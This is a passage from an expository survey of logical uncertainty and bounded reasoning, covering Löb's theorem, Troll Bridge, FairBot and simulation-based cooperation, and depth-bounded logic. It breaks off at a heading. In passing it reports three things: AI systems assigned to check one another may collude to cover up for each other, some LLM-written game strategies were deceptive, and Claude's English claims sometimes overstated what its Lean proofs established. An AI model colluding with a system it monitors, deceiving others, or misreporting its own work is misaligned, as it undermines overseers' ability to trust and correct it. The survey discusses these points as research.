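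A hypothesis of this kind also implies which programs the universe is running. Kosoy explained the test in a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent compares how the physical world would look if the program's output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If the two worlds never look alike, the universe is running the program. If they look exactly the same, the agent has no grounds for saying that it is. An intermediate case is a computer that has a 10 percent chance of crashing and showing a blank screen, whatever the program's output is. The two worlds then overlap by 10 percent, so the universe runs the program with probability 0.9.

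This test works only if the agent is unsure of the output in the infra-Bayesian sense, meaning that it doesn't assign the output a single probability. Kosoy reports that if the agent's belief is one ordinary probability distribution, the test is useless because its result is that more or less every program is always running.

Kosoy and Appel use the test to let an agent find itself in the world. In standard theories, the agent's hypotheses have to predict its own observations, so besides the laws of physics they need a complicated translation from particles to camera pixels. In physicalism, the agent looks for its own code, a program that takes its past observations and actions and outputs its next action. If, under a hypothesis, the world would look different depending on which arm the code would raise after seeing a red room, then that hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

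The tables assign outputs even to programs that never finish. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm. The agent will never see evidence about these imaginary outputs, so it stays uncertain about them. Classical logic likewise gives every undecidable sentence a truth value.

The tables contain program outputs, not general statements. When Filan suggested a program that checks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, Kosoy pointed out that no single program does this, because each run can check only a finite part of the claim. But checking a finished proof is a finite computation, so a table includes the proof checker's output. To conclude anything about infinitely many cases, the agent would also have to believe that what the checker accepts is true.

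Kosoy doesn't think physicalism adds anything to the account of logical uncertainty, which comes from infra-Bayesianism and the attached computer. Kosoy and Appel established the theory's basic mathematical properties but had not yet proved better regret bounds. When Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, she had made little progress on its open problems but had found no new ones. She thinks the strongest objection to the theory is its "monotonicity principle", under which, roughly, an agent can never consider the world worse because more computations are running in it. Many people don't want anyone to run a detailed simulation of a person in agony, and the theory has trouble representing that preference. Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting some strange philosophical claim.

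### Logic as a tool for theorists

Researchers can have good reasons to study logic even if no agent needs it built in. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers before it decided on a grant. One reviewer thought MIRI believed good practical reasoning would resemble logic so closely that any obstacle to proofs would also hinder practical reasoners. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, answered that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

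Soares wrote that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". But he expected any artificial general intelligence to face problems it could solve only by managing uncertainty while severely limited in what it could deduce. MIRI used logic because mathematics already had good tools for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7", and Soares said MIRI would happily switch to better ones. His prediction has held up so far, since the strongest AI systems of 2026, including those that prove theorems, are neural networks that learn from data.

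Soares treats choosing an action as a problem of logical uncertainty. Some mathematical function describes how good the world will be after each possible action. The agent can't compute this function, but it has to find an action with a high value. On this description, every agent that plans is uncertain about mathematics. This doesn't mean the agent needs sentences or proofs, because the auction agent also looks for good options and uses neither.

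Another reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics and doubted that they would run into the self-reference problems MIRI was studying. Soares replied that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate something that can't work, and that the problems aren't specific to logic. A simple case supports him. Suppose a device runs an agent's prediction program to find out what the agent expects the device to do, and then does the opposite. The prediction will be wrong whether the program is a theorem prover or a neural network. But the case involves only programs, so Kosoy's theory can describe it as easily as a theory of sentences can.

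A reviewer also objected to the kind of guarantee MIRI wanted. The reviewer cared less about how a system behaves in the limit than about whether a given system behaves reasonably, and cited a recent fix for a popular learning algorithm that tended to overestimate future rewards. Soares agreed that this was a good focus for research, but he thought other machine learning researchers were well placed to do it, so MIRI would contribute more by working on problems they were likely to neglect.

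*Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, a later essay, similarly describes MIRI's work on logic as an attempt to become less confused rather than a design for an AI. The essay also raises a doubt about mathematical safety research in general, because no one has really explained how even a machine that could prove any provable theorem on request would lead to a safe superintelligence.

Kosoy still works on agents that reason about programs. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she lists metacognitive agents among her group's main research areas and says the theory can explain both logical uncertainty and symbolic reasoning. Symbolic reasoning would then be a result of the theory rather than an assumption.

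Researchers also still use logical induction as a model. *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), a post in Demski's line of research, uses it to represent both how people make progress in science and philosophy and how AI systems improve over time. The aim is to find out when people would be justified in trusting an AI. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the mathematics and checked it in Lean. Several times, there was a big gap between what Claude claimed in English and what the Lean proof established. Lean also can't show whether logical inductors are a good model of people and AI systems, so the post leaves that judgement to humans.

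## Decision problems that turn on what an agent can prove

Kosoy wanted evidence that logic increases an agent's reward. The most direct evidence would be a decision problem in which an agent with built-in deduction earns more than an agent without it. Researchers have found some problems in which deduction lowers an agent's reward, and others in which deduction helps but so do other methods. Most of these problems rely on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

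### Löb's theorem

A formal system that contains arithmetic can describe its own proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "this system has a proof of φ". We might expect a trustworthy system to prove □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", for every φ. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system can't do this, because it proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ itself:

If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

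For example, if φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that the system has no proof of 0 = 1, and so is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

To prove the theorem, assume that the system proves □φ → φ. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence ψ that amounts to "if I have a proof, then φ is true". The system can then reason as follows:

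1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so the system can also prove that ψ has one. Combining this with ψ gives a proof of φ.
2. So if ψ has a proof, φ has one too, and by the assumption φ is then true.
3. Step 2 has just established "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true", which is ψ. So ψ has a proof.
4. By step 2, φ is true.

None of these steps uses the law of excluded middle. The theorem therefore also holds in intuitionistic arithmetic, which has the axioms of Peano arithmetic without that law. So a designer can't avoid the theorem's consequences by giving the agent a constructive logic.

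### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem due mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, for a reward of 10, or wade through it, for a reward of 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, a troll blows it up and the agent gets −10. (This troll is unrelated to the one that misleads agents with true theorems.) In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe it is consistent, so an agent that just walked across should get 10.

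The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do this, my reward will be that". It picks the action with the highest proven reward, and it stays off the bridge unless a proof favours crossing. Let φ be "if the agent crosses, its reward is −10". Peano arithmetic supports the following argument:

1. Suppose φ has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Given its code, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gives a reward of 0 or 10.
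3. Tracing the agent's program step by step also gives a proof that it crosses. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the reward is −10 and that it is 0 or 10, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the reward is −10.
5. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof.

An agent that searches long enough finds this proof. The agent also proves that staying off the bridge gives 0, so it doesn't cross. The same argument works in intuitionistic arithmetic, because the only cases the argument distinguishes are the possible results of the agent's own search.

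Demski doesn't object to the agent's refusal to cross, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. He finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, as if stepping onto it could make arithmetic inconsistent. One reader defended the agent by arguing that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do.

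Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only weak players put their queen in danger and that a weak player would get the next three moves wrong, so the player rejects a winning move. The mistake is to treat the move as evidence of incompetence before working out where it leads.

In a version with probabilities, the mistake leaves the agent worse off. The agent follows a safeguard called the chicken rule, which makes it take any action that it is certain it won't take. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Without the rule, an agent that could prove it won't take some action could also prove that the action leads to disaster, since anything follows from a false assumption, and it might reject a good option for that reason. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent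 crosses because of the chicken rule.

If the agent has proved that crossing gives −10, only the chicken rule can make it cross, and then the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing gives −10. An agent that put the chance of an explosion at 1 percent would value crossing at 9.8 and cross. But the logical agent values crossing at −10 no matter how reliable it considers its own logic, and it would still refuse to cross if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

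Experience doesn't solve the problem either. Demski considers an agent that relies on a logical inductor, faces the bridge repeatedly, and sometimes acts at random in order to learn. The troll counts a random crossing as dumb and punishes it too. The agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until one day it notices the proof and stops crossing for good. (Demski states this result but leaves out its proof.)

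A typical reinforcement learning agent never looks for such a proof. The troll can punish its random crossings, so an agent that starts pessimistic about the bridge may never learn that deliberate crossings are safe. But an agent that starts optimistic crosses deliberately, gets 10, and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski says that a genuine Troll Bridge must stop the agent whatever it believes at the start, yet leave it an obvious way to succeed. A troll that punished everyone without a record of successful crossings would meet the first condition but not the second, because no one could ever build such a record.

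The agent could avoid this problem by being less than certain of what it has proved. Demski finds this unprincipled, because the usual betting arguments favour following proofs closely, and an agent improved to do so would again refuse to cross. Demski prefers to separate the reward the agent expects given that it crosses from its estimate of what crossing would cause. The two should agree in real situations. But if a proof that crossing is bad doesn't have to lower the causal estimate, the agent might cross anyway, and the argument for φ fails. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that works this way.

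Demski uses such situations to test theories of decision-making and doesn't claim that they are common. Troll Bridge counts against making deduction a binding rule for action, but not against using proofs as one guide among several.

### Trusting a successor and being predictable

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for a proof-based agent to hand over its work, even to its own future self. Suppose the agent and its successor use the same formal system, and each carries out only plans that it has proved safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to prove "if the successor proves this plan safe, then the plan is safe" for plans it hasn't examined. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for plans that it could prove safe itself. The agent can still check any proof that the successor shows it. It can also approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each successor in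 a long line would be weaker than the one before.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their way of making decisions over time, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected reward. The obstacle therefore comes from requiring an agent to have proof before it acts, and a designer doesn't have to require that.

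Thinking harder can also hurt an agent whose predictor has less computing power. Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if a quick analysis of the agent's program confirms that the agent won't take a second box containing $1,000. If the agent's reasoning is too complicated for this analysis, the closed box stays empty whatever the agent decides. Kosoy expects that if the game were repeated, her agent with an attached computer would learn not to use the computer, to make itself easier to predict. This works only if the rest of the agent is simple enough for the predictor to analyse.

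### The 2021 exchange on respecting logic

In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski told Kosoy that an agent can solve Troll Bridge in a meaningful way only if it "respects logic", and that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect logic. Kosoy asked him to define the phrase and to give a scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason.

Demski offered two definitions of an agent that respects logic. The first requires the agent to give probability 1 to everything provable within some limit on proof length, and the second requires it to give probability 0 to everything refutable within such a limit. The definitions are equivalent if the system is consistent. In an inconsistent system every sentence is both provable and refutable, so without a length limit the first definition would make the agent believe everything and the second would make it believe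 nothing.

Demski had no scenario to offer and didn't want to argue that an agent is defective if it doesn't respect logic. An infra-Bayesian agent might handle Troll Bridge well by discarding hypotheses that do badly there, but Demski objected that this would teach us little about correct reasoning. A very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning presumably reasons logically somewhere inside, and a theory that leaves this reasoning out can't explain how the agent gets past the troll. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of provability logic, but didn't know what would come of it.

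They also disagreed about betting arguments. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about traders who could exploit its beliefs if its environment doesn't allow such trades. Demski agreed that this was a weakness but pointed out that these arguments keep leading to properties that seem desirable for other reasons.

Demski also thought that a rational agent may change its mind just by thinking, without applying a fixed rule to new observations. Kosoy answered that Turing reinforcement learning allows this, because the outputs of the agent's computer act as evidence that an observer who watches only the outside world can't see.

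Demski's concession matters because he is one of the main defenders of logic in this debate. But there may still be a decision problem that depends on what an agent can prove, and games between programs may be the best place to look for one.

### Cooperation by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who choose independently both defect.

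In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that cooperation in the game can be stable if each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. For example, a program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. Anyone who submits a different program against this one gets at most $1. But this program also defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment in the code. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview by Filan, describes a real tournament in which many programs used a looser test of the text, looking for a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you".

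A program can instead base its choice on what it can prove the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) studies FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different styles, although each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Andrew Critch put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists without a hint, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. To see why the FairBots cooperate, let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot can prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and φ is true. By Löb's theorem,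 φ therefore has a proof, so both cooperate.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. FairBots that stop searching at a certain length still cooperate, provided that the limit is high enough. But the search takes a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, and a brute-force search would have to check all of them before concluding that no proof of that length exists.

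The limit can also change which program wins. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) match a limited FairBot against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The outcome had been an open problem. They use a formal system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into its mirror image, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot can't cooperate, because it would have proved that its opponent cooperates when the opponent in fact defects. So FairBot defects and gets $3, while the mirror image cooperates and gets nothing.

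The mirror image loses because it can't prove that FairBot defects. FairBot does defect, and one can prove this by following its failed search to the end, but every such proof is longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to formalise their framework and check the result.

When programs see only part of each other's code, cooperation stops being stable if a player can change its move without changing anything its opponent sees. In experiments with fixed programs, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that was stable and the amount that emerged as more successful programs spread through a population. But cooperation can be unwelcome, for example when one AI system has the job of checking another and they cover up for each other instead.

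### Cooperation by simulation

FairBot can do little with an opponent whose behaviour is too hard to prove anything about, such as a large neural network. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that runs its opponent instead. With a small probability ε it cooperates straight away. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it, and copies the simulated move. (Kosoy has also proposed a simulation game with random stopping.)

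When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, and so on. If ε is 5 percent, a chain of simulations has 20 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates without simulating anyone, and every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program still cooperates 5 percent of the time, so the defector averages $1.10. That is more than the $1 it would get from FairBot but much less than the $2 it could have had by cooperating.

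No step requires a formal system, but the program has to be able to run its opponent, which takes at least as long as the opponent takes to choose. Proving what the opponent will do can be quicker if the opponent is slow but predictable. For example, if a program calculates for a year and then cooperates regardless of the result, it is easy to prove that it will cooperate without running it.

Simulation also gets harder with more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, and ε is 5 percent, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) avoids this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that simulations at the same level stop together. The paper proves that simulation can then support all the stable outcomes that Tennenholtz found,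 and that it can't support all of them without shared random numbers.

A program that uses proof can also cooperate with one that uses simulation. Suppose FairBot meets Oesterheld's program. If FairBot can prove that the program always cooperates, FairBot cooperates, so the program's simulation of FairBot results in cooperation and the program always cooperates. Löb's theorem then implies that FairBot can prove that the program always cooperates, so both cooperate.

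So built-in deduction is one way to cooperate, and in two-player games simulation achieves much the same without logic. The case for proof is strongest when the opponent is too slow to simulate but simple enough to analyse. Even then, the agent could call a theorem prover when it needs one, as Kosoy's agent can.

### Players that learn to read each other

Programs can also learn to cooperate. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), each learning agent can predict how its opponent will respond to it. Each agent must ignore its opponent with at least a small probability, much as in Oesterheld's program, so that the two don't predict each other forever. The agents also consider how their choices affect what the opponent learns. This combination reliably led to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

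Language models can now write the programs for such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict and classify the strategies in other programs, then had models submit their own. Over repeated games, the models revised their code in response to their opponents. Being able to read an opponent's code made cooperation possible, and some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others simply maximised their own payoff or were deceptive.

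*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies. Its appendix uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate. That proof applies to programs that act on valid proofs, not to a language model that reads an opponent's strategy and judges what it will do. If the model misreads the strategy, it may cooperate with a defector, which FairBot never does.

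Kosoy's theory does not yet explain how an agent learns to read code. She expects a good learning algorithm could find out by trial which axioms are useful. But an agent that meets each opponent only once would have to learn what source code means from dealing with many different opponents. Kosoy believes this can be done but has only vague ideas about how.

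## Classical logic reduced to what a limited reasoner can afford

Philosophers and logicians have proposed several ways to keep the rules of classical logic but require an agent to recognise only some of their consequences. The proposals differ in how they select those consequences and in how much computation they save.

### What full consequence costs

Classical logic without "for every" and "there is" is propositional logic, and a program can answer any question about it by filling in a truth table. The table for 100 letters has 2^100 rows. Other methods exist, but most computer scientists believe that no method runs in polynomial time, because deciding whether a conclusion follows from some premises in classical propositional logic is coNP-complete. "coNP" means that a "no" answer has a short certificate that anyone can check quickly, in this case a single row in which the premises are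 true and the conclusion is false. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem of this kind. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

This claim is about the hardest cases. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle industrial problems with more than a million letters, but they can fail on problems that look trivial. A child can see by counting that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20 holes, and writing out this claim takes 420 letters. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that in resolution, the proof method behind most of these solvers, the shortest proof of such a claim grows exponentially with the number of holes.

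Using probabilities doesn't avoid the cost, since a coherent agent has to be certain of every truth of propositional logic.

### Consequences the agent has noticed

The statistician I. J. Good argued that a probability can change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving", and later "dynamic". His main example was a chess program, whose estimate of White's chances changes as it examines more sequences of moves, even though the position on the board stays the same.

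Good also wanted a rational agent to take the cost of thinking into account. Suppose Savage's bettor can win $10 by naming a remote digit of π. A guess is worth $1 on average and a calculation makes the prize certain, so the calculation is worth doing only if it costs less than $9. But estimating the value of a calculation also takes calculation, so at some point the agent has to rely on a rule of thumb.

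Ian Hacking's proposal appeared in 1967, directly after Savage's paper in the same journal. Hacking replaced "logically impossible" with "known by this person to be impossible". An agent must give φ probability 1 if it knows φ, and if it knows that φ and ψ can't both hold, it must give "φ or ψ" the sum of their probabilities. Logical relations it hasn't noticed don't constrain its probabilities. Hacking used a strict sense of "know", in which someone can know p and know that p implies q without knowing q, if they have never put the two together. On this view, Savage's bettor does nothing wrong by giving each digit a chance of one in ten.

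Under Hacking's rule, an agent may treat an impossible case as possible until it knows the case is impossible, which also answers the question Pettigrew's logic student raised. This is very lenient, because an agent could be certain of "A or B" and of "not A", give B a probability of 0.2, and face no criticism as long as it never thought about them together. Thinking less therefore makes it easier to be coherent. Good's accounting gives some grounds for criticizing such an agent, since losing a large bet on B to save one second of thought is a bad trade.

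Gaifman's 2004 proposal requires coherence only within a limited set of sentences. It counts only the logical relations that the agent can establish without leaving the set, whether or not the agent has noticed them. For example, someone with pencil and paper might consider whether an odd 200-digit number is prime. About one in 230 such numbers is. If the set also contains "the number is divisible by 3", the person's probabilities must reflect that this would rule out its being prime. Once they have added up the digits and ruled out 3, the probability that the number is prime rises to about one in 150. The sentences that record a full primality test lie outside the set, so the probability doesn't have to be 0 or 1.

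The set has to stay small because coherence over all combinations of 20 basic sentences already involves about a million cases, and 100 sentences involve 2^100. The probabilities can also change when the agent adds a sentence to the set. Gaifman accepted this and held that such probabilities depend on context.

### How far from coherent an agent is

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept coherence as the ideal but measured how far an agent falls short of it. Their measure, published from 2000 onwards, divides the loss an opponent can guarantee by the amount at risk.

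Suppose an agent gives "A or B" a probability of 0.9 but gives A and B only 0.3 each. This is incoherent, because the probability of "A or B" can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of A and B. An opponent sells the agent a $1 ticket on "A or B" for 90 cents and buys $1 tickets on A and on B from the agent for 30 cents each. The agent has paid 30 cents overall.

| A | B | Agent collects on "A or B" | Agent owes on A and B | Agent's result |
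|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | $1 | $1 | –$0.30 |
| false | true | $1 | $1 | –$0.30 |
| true | true | $1 | $2 | –$1.30 |
| false | false | $0 | $0 | –$0.30 |

The agent loses at least 30 cents in every case. On the separate bets, it could lose at most 90, 70 and 70 cents, or $2.30 in total. Its degree of incoherence is 0.30 divided by 2.30, about 13 percent, and no other mix of stakes gives the opponent a better ratio. If the agent had given A and B 0.44 each, it would be about 1 percent.

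This partly answers Lopez-Wild's complaint in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that the ideal theory can't distinguish a careful planner from someone who decides by reading tea leaves, since both are incoherent. The planner will usually be much less incoherent.

For mathematics, however, the measure gives odd results. An agent that gives a true claim about a remote digit of π a probability of 0.5 and sells a ticket on it is certain to lose everything it risks, so its incoherence is 100 percent. An agent that was 99 percent sure of the truth would risk and lose only a cent, but it would also score 100 percent. Schervish and colleagues also considered other scales, such as dividing the loss by the face value of the tickets, which gives the two agents 50 percent and 1 percent. But a reasonable person who hasn't computed the digit still looks worse on that scale than the agent in the table,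 which scores 10 percent. To excuse ignorance of π but not mistakes about "or", we would have to let the agent count some impossible cases as possible, and the measure doesn't determine which.

### Depth-bounded logic

The logician Marcello D'Agostino, with Marcelo Finger and Dov Gabbay, drew such a line in 2013. Their depth-bounded logics distinguish the information an agent actually holds from the information it supposes for the sake of argument. Inferences that use only information the agent holds have depth 0, and each supposition made inside another adds one to the depth.

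At any moment the agent may hold the information that a sentence is true, hold the information that it is false, or hold neither. Someone who hears that the keys are in the drawer or the coat holds "A or B" without holding either A or B. The rules for depth 0 say what the agent can add to its information. For example:

- From "A and B", add A and add B.
- From A, add "A or B".
- From "A or B" and "not A", add B.
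- From "not (A and B)" and A, add "not B".

If the keys are in the drawer or the coat, and they aren't in the drawer, it follows at depth 0 that they are in the coat, because the agent needs only the two premises it already holds.

Now suppose the agent holds "A or B" and "A or not B". A follows from these in classical logic, but no rule for depth 0 leads to it, because the rule for using an "or" sentence needs one of its halves to be false, and the agent doesn't know whether either half is. It has to reason by cases:

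1. Suppose B is true. Then "not B" is false, so "A or not B" gives A.
2. Suppose B is false. Then "A or B" gives A.
3. B is either true or false, and A follows in both cases, so A is true.

This takes one supposition, so A follows at depth 1. In general, a conclusion follows at depth k + 1 if the agent can reach it by splitting on some sentence and reasoning at depth k in each case. Making several splits in sequence does not add depth, because depth measures how many suppositions are nested inside one another.

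Step 3 relies on the excluded middle, a classical law that the agent can derive only by making suppositions. At depth 0 the agent can't derive "A or not A", because there are no premises for the rules to work on. At depth 1 it can, by supposing A and then supposing not A.

Every level of the hierarchy is decidable in polynomial time, as long as the agent makes suppositions only about a suitably limited list of sentences, such as the premises, the conclusion and their parts. At depth 0, each application of a rule adds a sentence from the list or its negation, so an agent with a list of 100 sentences can make at most 200 additions. Trying each sentence and its negation as a supposition takes 200 of these depth-0 calculations. Two suppositions, one inside the other, take 40,000, and three take 8 million. Reusing the results of earlier splits takes further passes, but the total remains polynomial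 at any fixed depth.

The degree of the polynomial rises with the depth, so the hierarchy as a whole takes as much computation as classical logic. Every classical consequence can be derived at some depth, because an agent that makes a supposition about every letter has in effect filled in the truth table. But no fixed depth is enough for pigeonhole problems of every size. If one were, the proofs would grow only polynomially, which later extensions of Haken's theorem rule out.

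Depth-bounded logic is stricter than Hacking's rule because the agent must accept everything that follows at its depth, whether or not it has thought about it. But inconsistent beliefs commit the agent to every sentence only if the contradiction can be derived at that depth. An agent that reasons at depth 1 can therefore still reason sensibly from beliefs whose contradiction can first be derived at depth 5.

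Depth doesn't measure the length of a calculation, however. If we write out the whole calculation of a digit of π in propositional logic, each step follows from earlier ones without any suppositions, so the digit follows at depth 0 no matter how many steps it takes. Savage's bettor is excused from knowing the digit because this description would be far too long to write down, but a limit on depth doesn't restrict length. The hierarchy fits problems in which an agent has to search through alternatives, such as filling in a sudoku.

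### The workshop of February 2026

Researchers in this field presented more recent work at an online workshop on 25–27 February 2026 (LUCI Lab, *Workshop Logic and Bounded Rationality*, 2026). According to the workshop's *Abstracts* (2026), Carlos Caleiro and Sérgio Marcelino can systematically build polynomial-time hierarchies for a large family of logics, whereas earlier researchers had mostly worked on one logic at a time. Alejandro Solares-Rojas, D'Agostino and Ricardo Rodriguez have extended the approach to intuitionistic logic.

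Gerhard Lakemeyer presented a similar hierarchy for statements with "for every" and "there is". At level 0, an agent believes the sentences in its knowledge base and their simple consequences, and higher levels take more effort. Every consequence appears at some level, and each level is tractable under what Lakemeyer calls reasonable assumptions. But no program can compute in advance which level the agent will need, for much the same reason that none can compute deadlines for a logical inductor's prices.

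Depth may also predict which problems people find hard. Federica Conte compared the predictions of depth-bounded logic and a rival psychological theory, mental models, with the answers of more than 36,000 applicants to Italian psychology degrees. The problems included 34 propositional ones of varying complexity. Conte reports that the predictions matched the answers in some cases and did badly in others, but the abstract gives no figures. Good predictions would support depth as a measure of human difficulty, but they wouldn't show that it suits a machine, which can keep track of far more suppositions at once.

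### Degrees of belief at a limited depth

An agent also needs degrees of belief suited to its limits. In 2020, Hykel Hosni and Paolo Baldi proposed such degrees of belief, based on the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. A belief function distributes a total weight of 1 over pieces of information. The agent's belief in a sentence is the combined weight of the pieces from which the sentence follows.

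Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, illustrate the need for non-additive degrees of belief with an urn of red, blue and green balls. The agent knows that a third of the balls are red, but nothing about how the rest divide. It can put weight 1/3 on "red" and 2/3 on "blue or green", without dividing the 2/3 between them. Its beliefs in "blue" and in "green" are then both 0, although its belief in "blue or green" is 2/3. These numbers break the addition rule, but they represent the agent's information better than giving each colour 1/3 would.

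A Dutch book argument supports belief functions too, if the bets follow different rules. In the usual argument, every ticket eventually pays or fails. Hosni and Landes describe a version due to the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray, in which a ticket pays only if the sentence follows from the information the agent ends up with, so someone who holds tickets on both φ and not-φ may collect nothing. Under these rules, an agent avoids a sure loss exactly when its degrees of belief fit some belief function. Logical induction instead counts such a pair of tickets as worth $1 from the start.

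The depth-bounded version changes what "follows" means. For example, an agent might put weight 0.7 on a report of "A or B" and "A or not B", and the other 0.3 on no information.

| Sentence | Belief at depth 0 | Belief at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 |
| not A | 0 | 0 |
| A or not A | 0 | 1 |

Both columns use the same evidence and differ only in the reasoning. Hosni considers this separation of evidence from degrees of belief important, and suggests it could help analyse disagreements between scientific experts. He and Baldi proved that the depth-bounded functions approach an ordinary belief function as the depth grows. They also found conditions under which the functions approach a probability, roughly that no weight remains on information that leaves questions open.

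These beliefs change with thought, as Good wanted, and at each depth the agent knows which inferences they are based on. But a belief of 0 in A at depth 0 does not indicate whether A is likely to be true. A logical inductor can learn to expect a theorem before it is proved, whereas these beliefs rise only when the agent completes the inference. If the agent bets only as much as its belief supports, it will also turn down many good bets, for the same reason that the infra-Bayesian agent considered a ticket on an unmodelled bit worthless.

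### What any program could do

Lopez-Wild's computable Bayesian epistemology sets a much looser limit. The agent must be a computer program, but the program can use any amount of time and memory. If no program can meet some requirement on beliefs, then no real agent can, so Lopez-Wild concludes that the requirement doesn't apply to real agents.

The main result is Lopez-Wild's proof that no program can compute probabilities that obey the addition rule for every finite collection of outcomes but not for infinite collections. Bruno de Finetti wanted to allow such probabilities, as in a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Each number in the lottery has probability 0, and adding infinitely many zeros gives 0, but the chance that some number wins is 1.

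The proof assumes that the program receives a set of numbers piece by piece, through facts such as "it contains 1" and "it contains 2". The program must output a first estimate after finitely many facts, because if it waited forever it would compute nothing. If the set contains every number, the correct probability is 1, so at some point, say after receiving the numbers up to a million, the program must output something near 1. But the next fact might be that the set contains nothing above a million. The set would then be finite, its correct probability would be 0, and the estimate would be wrong.

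This result depends on how the agent learns what the set is. Suppose every set is finite or leaves out only finitely many numbers, and the agent gets a complete description of it, such as "every number except 3 and 5". A program can then immediately compute whether the lottery gives the set 0 or 1. The piecemeal format Lopez-Wild uses is standard in the mathematics of computing with infinite objects, and it also works for sets that have no finite description. But an agent that reasons in sentences works with finite descriptions. For sentences about whole numbers, the counterpart of the stronger kind of additivity is Gaifman's condition, which no program can satisfy for all of arithmetic, even in the limit. Lopez-Wild's conclusion that limited agents should satisfy the stronger kind of additivity therefore doesn't carry over to logical uncertainty.

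A more relevant result from this research programme is the proof by Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel that no program can be coherent about arithmetic. Lopez-Wild also cites a 2019 proof by Ackerman, Freer and Roy that no program can carry out Bayesian updating in every case, and asks which updating rule should replace it.

Still, this limit is loose. A program with unlimited time can fill in a truth table with 2^100 rows, so by Lopez-Wild's standard, an agent has no excuse for missing any consequence in propositional logic, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe to find.

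### Whether any limit is arbitrary

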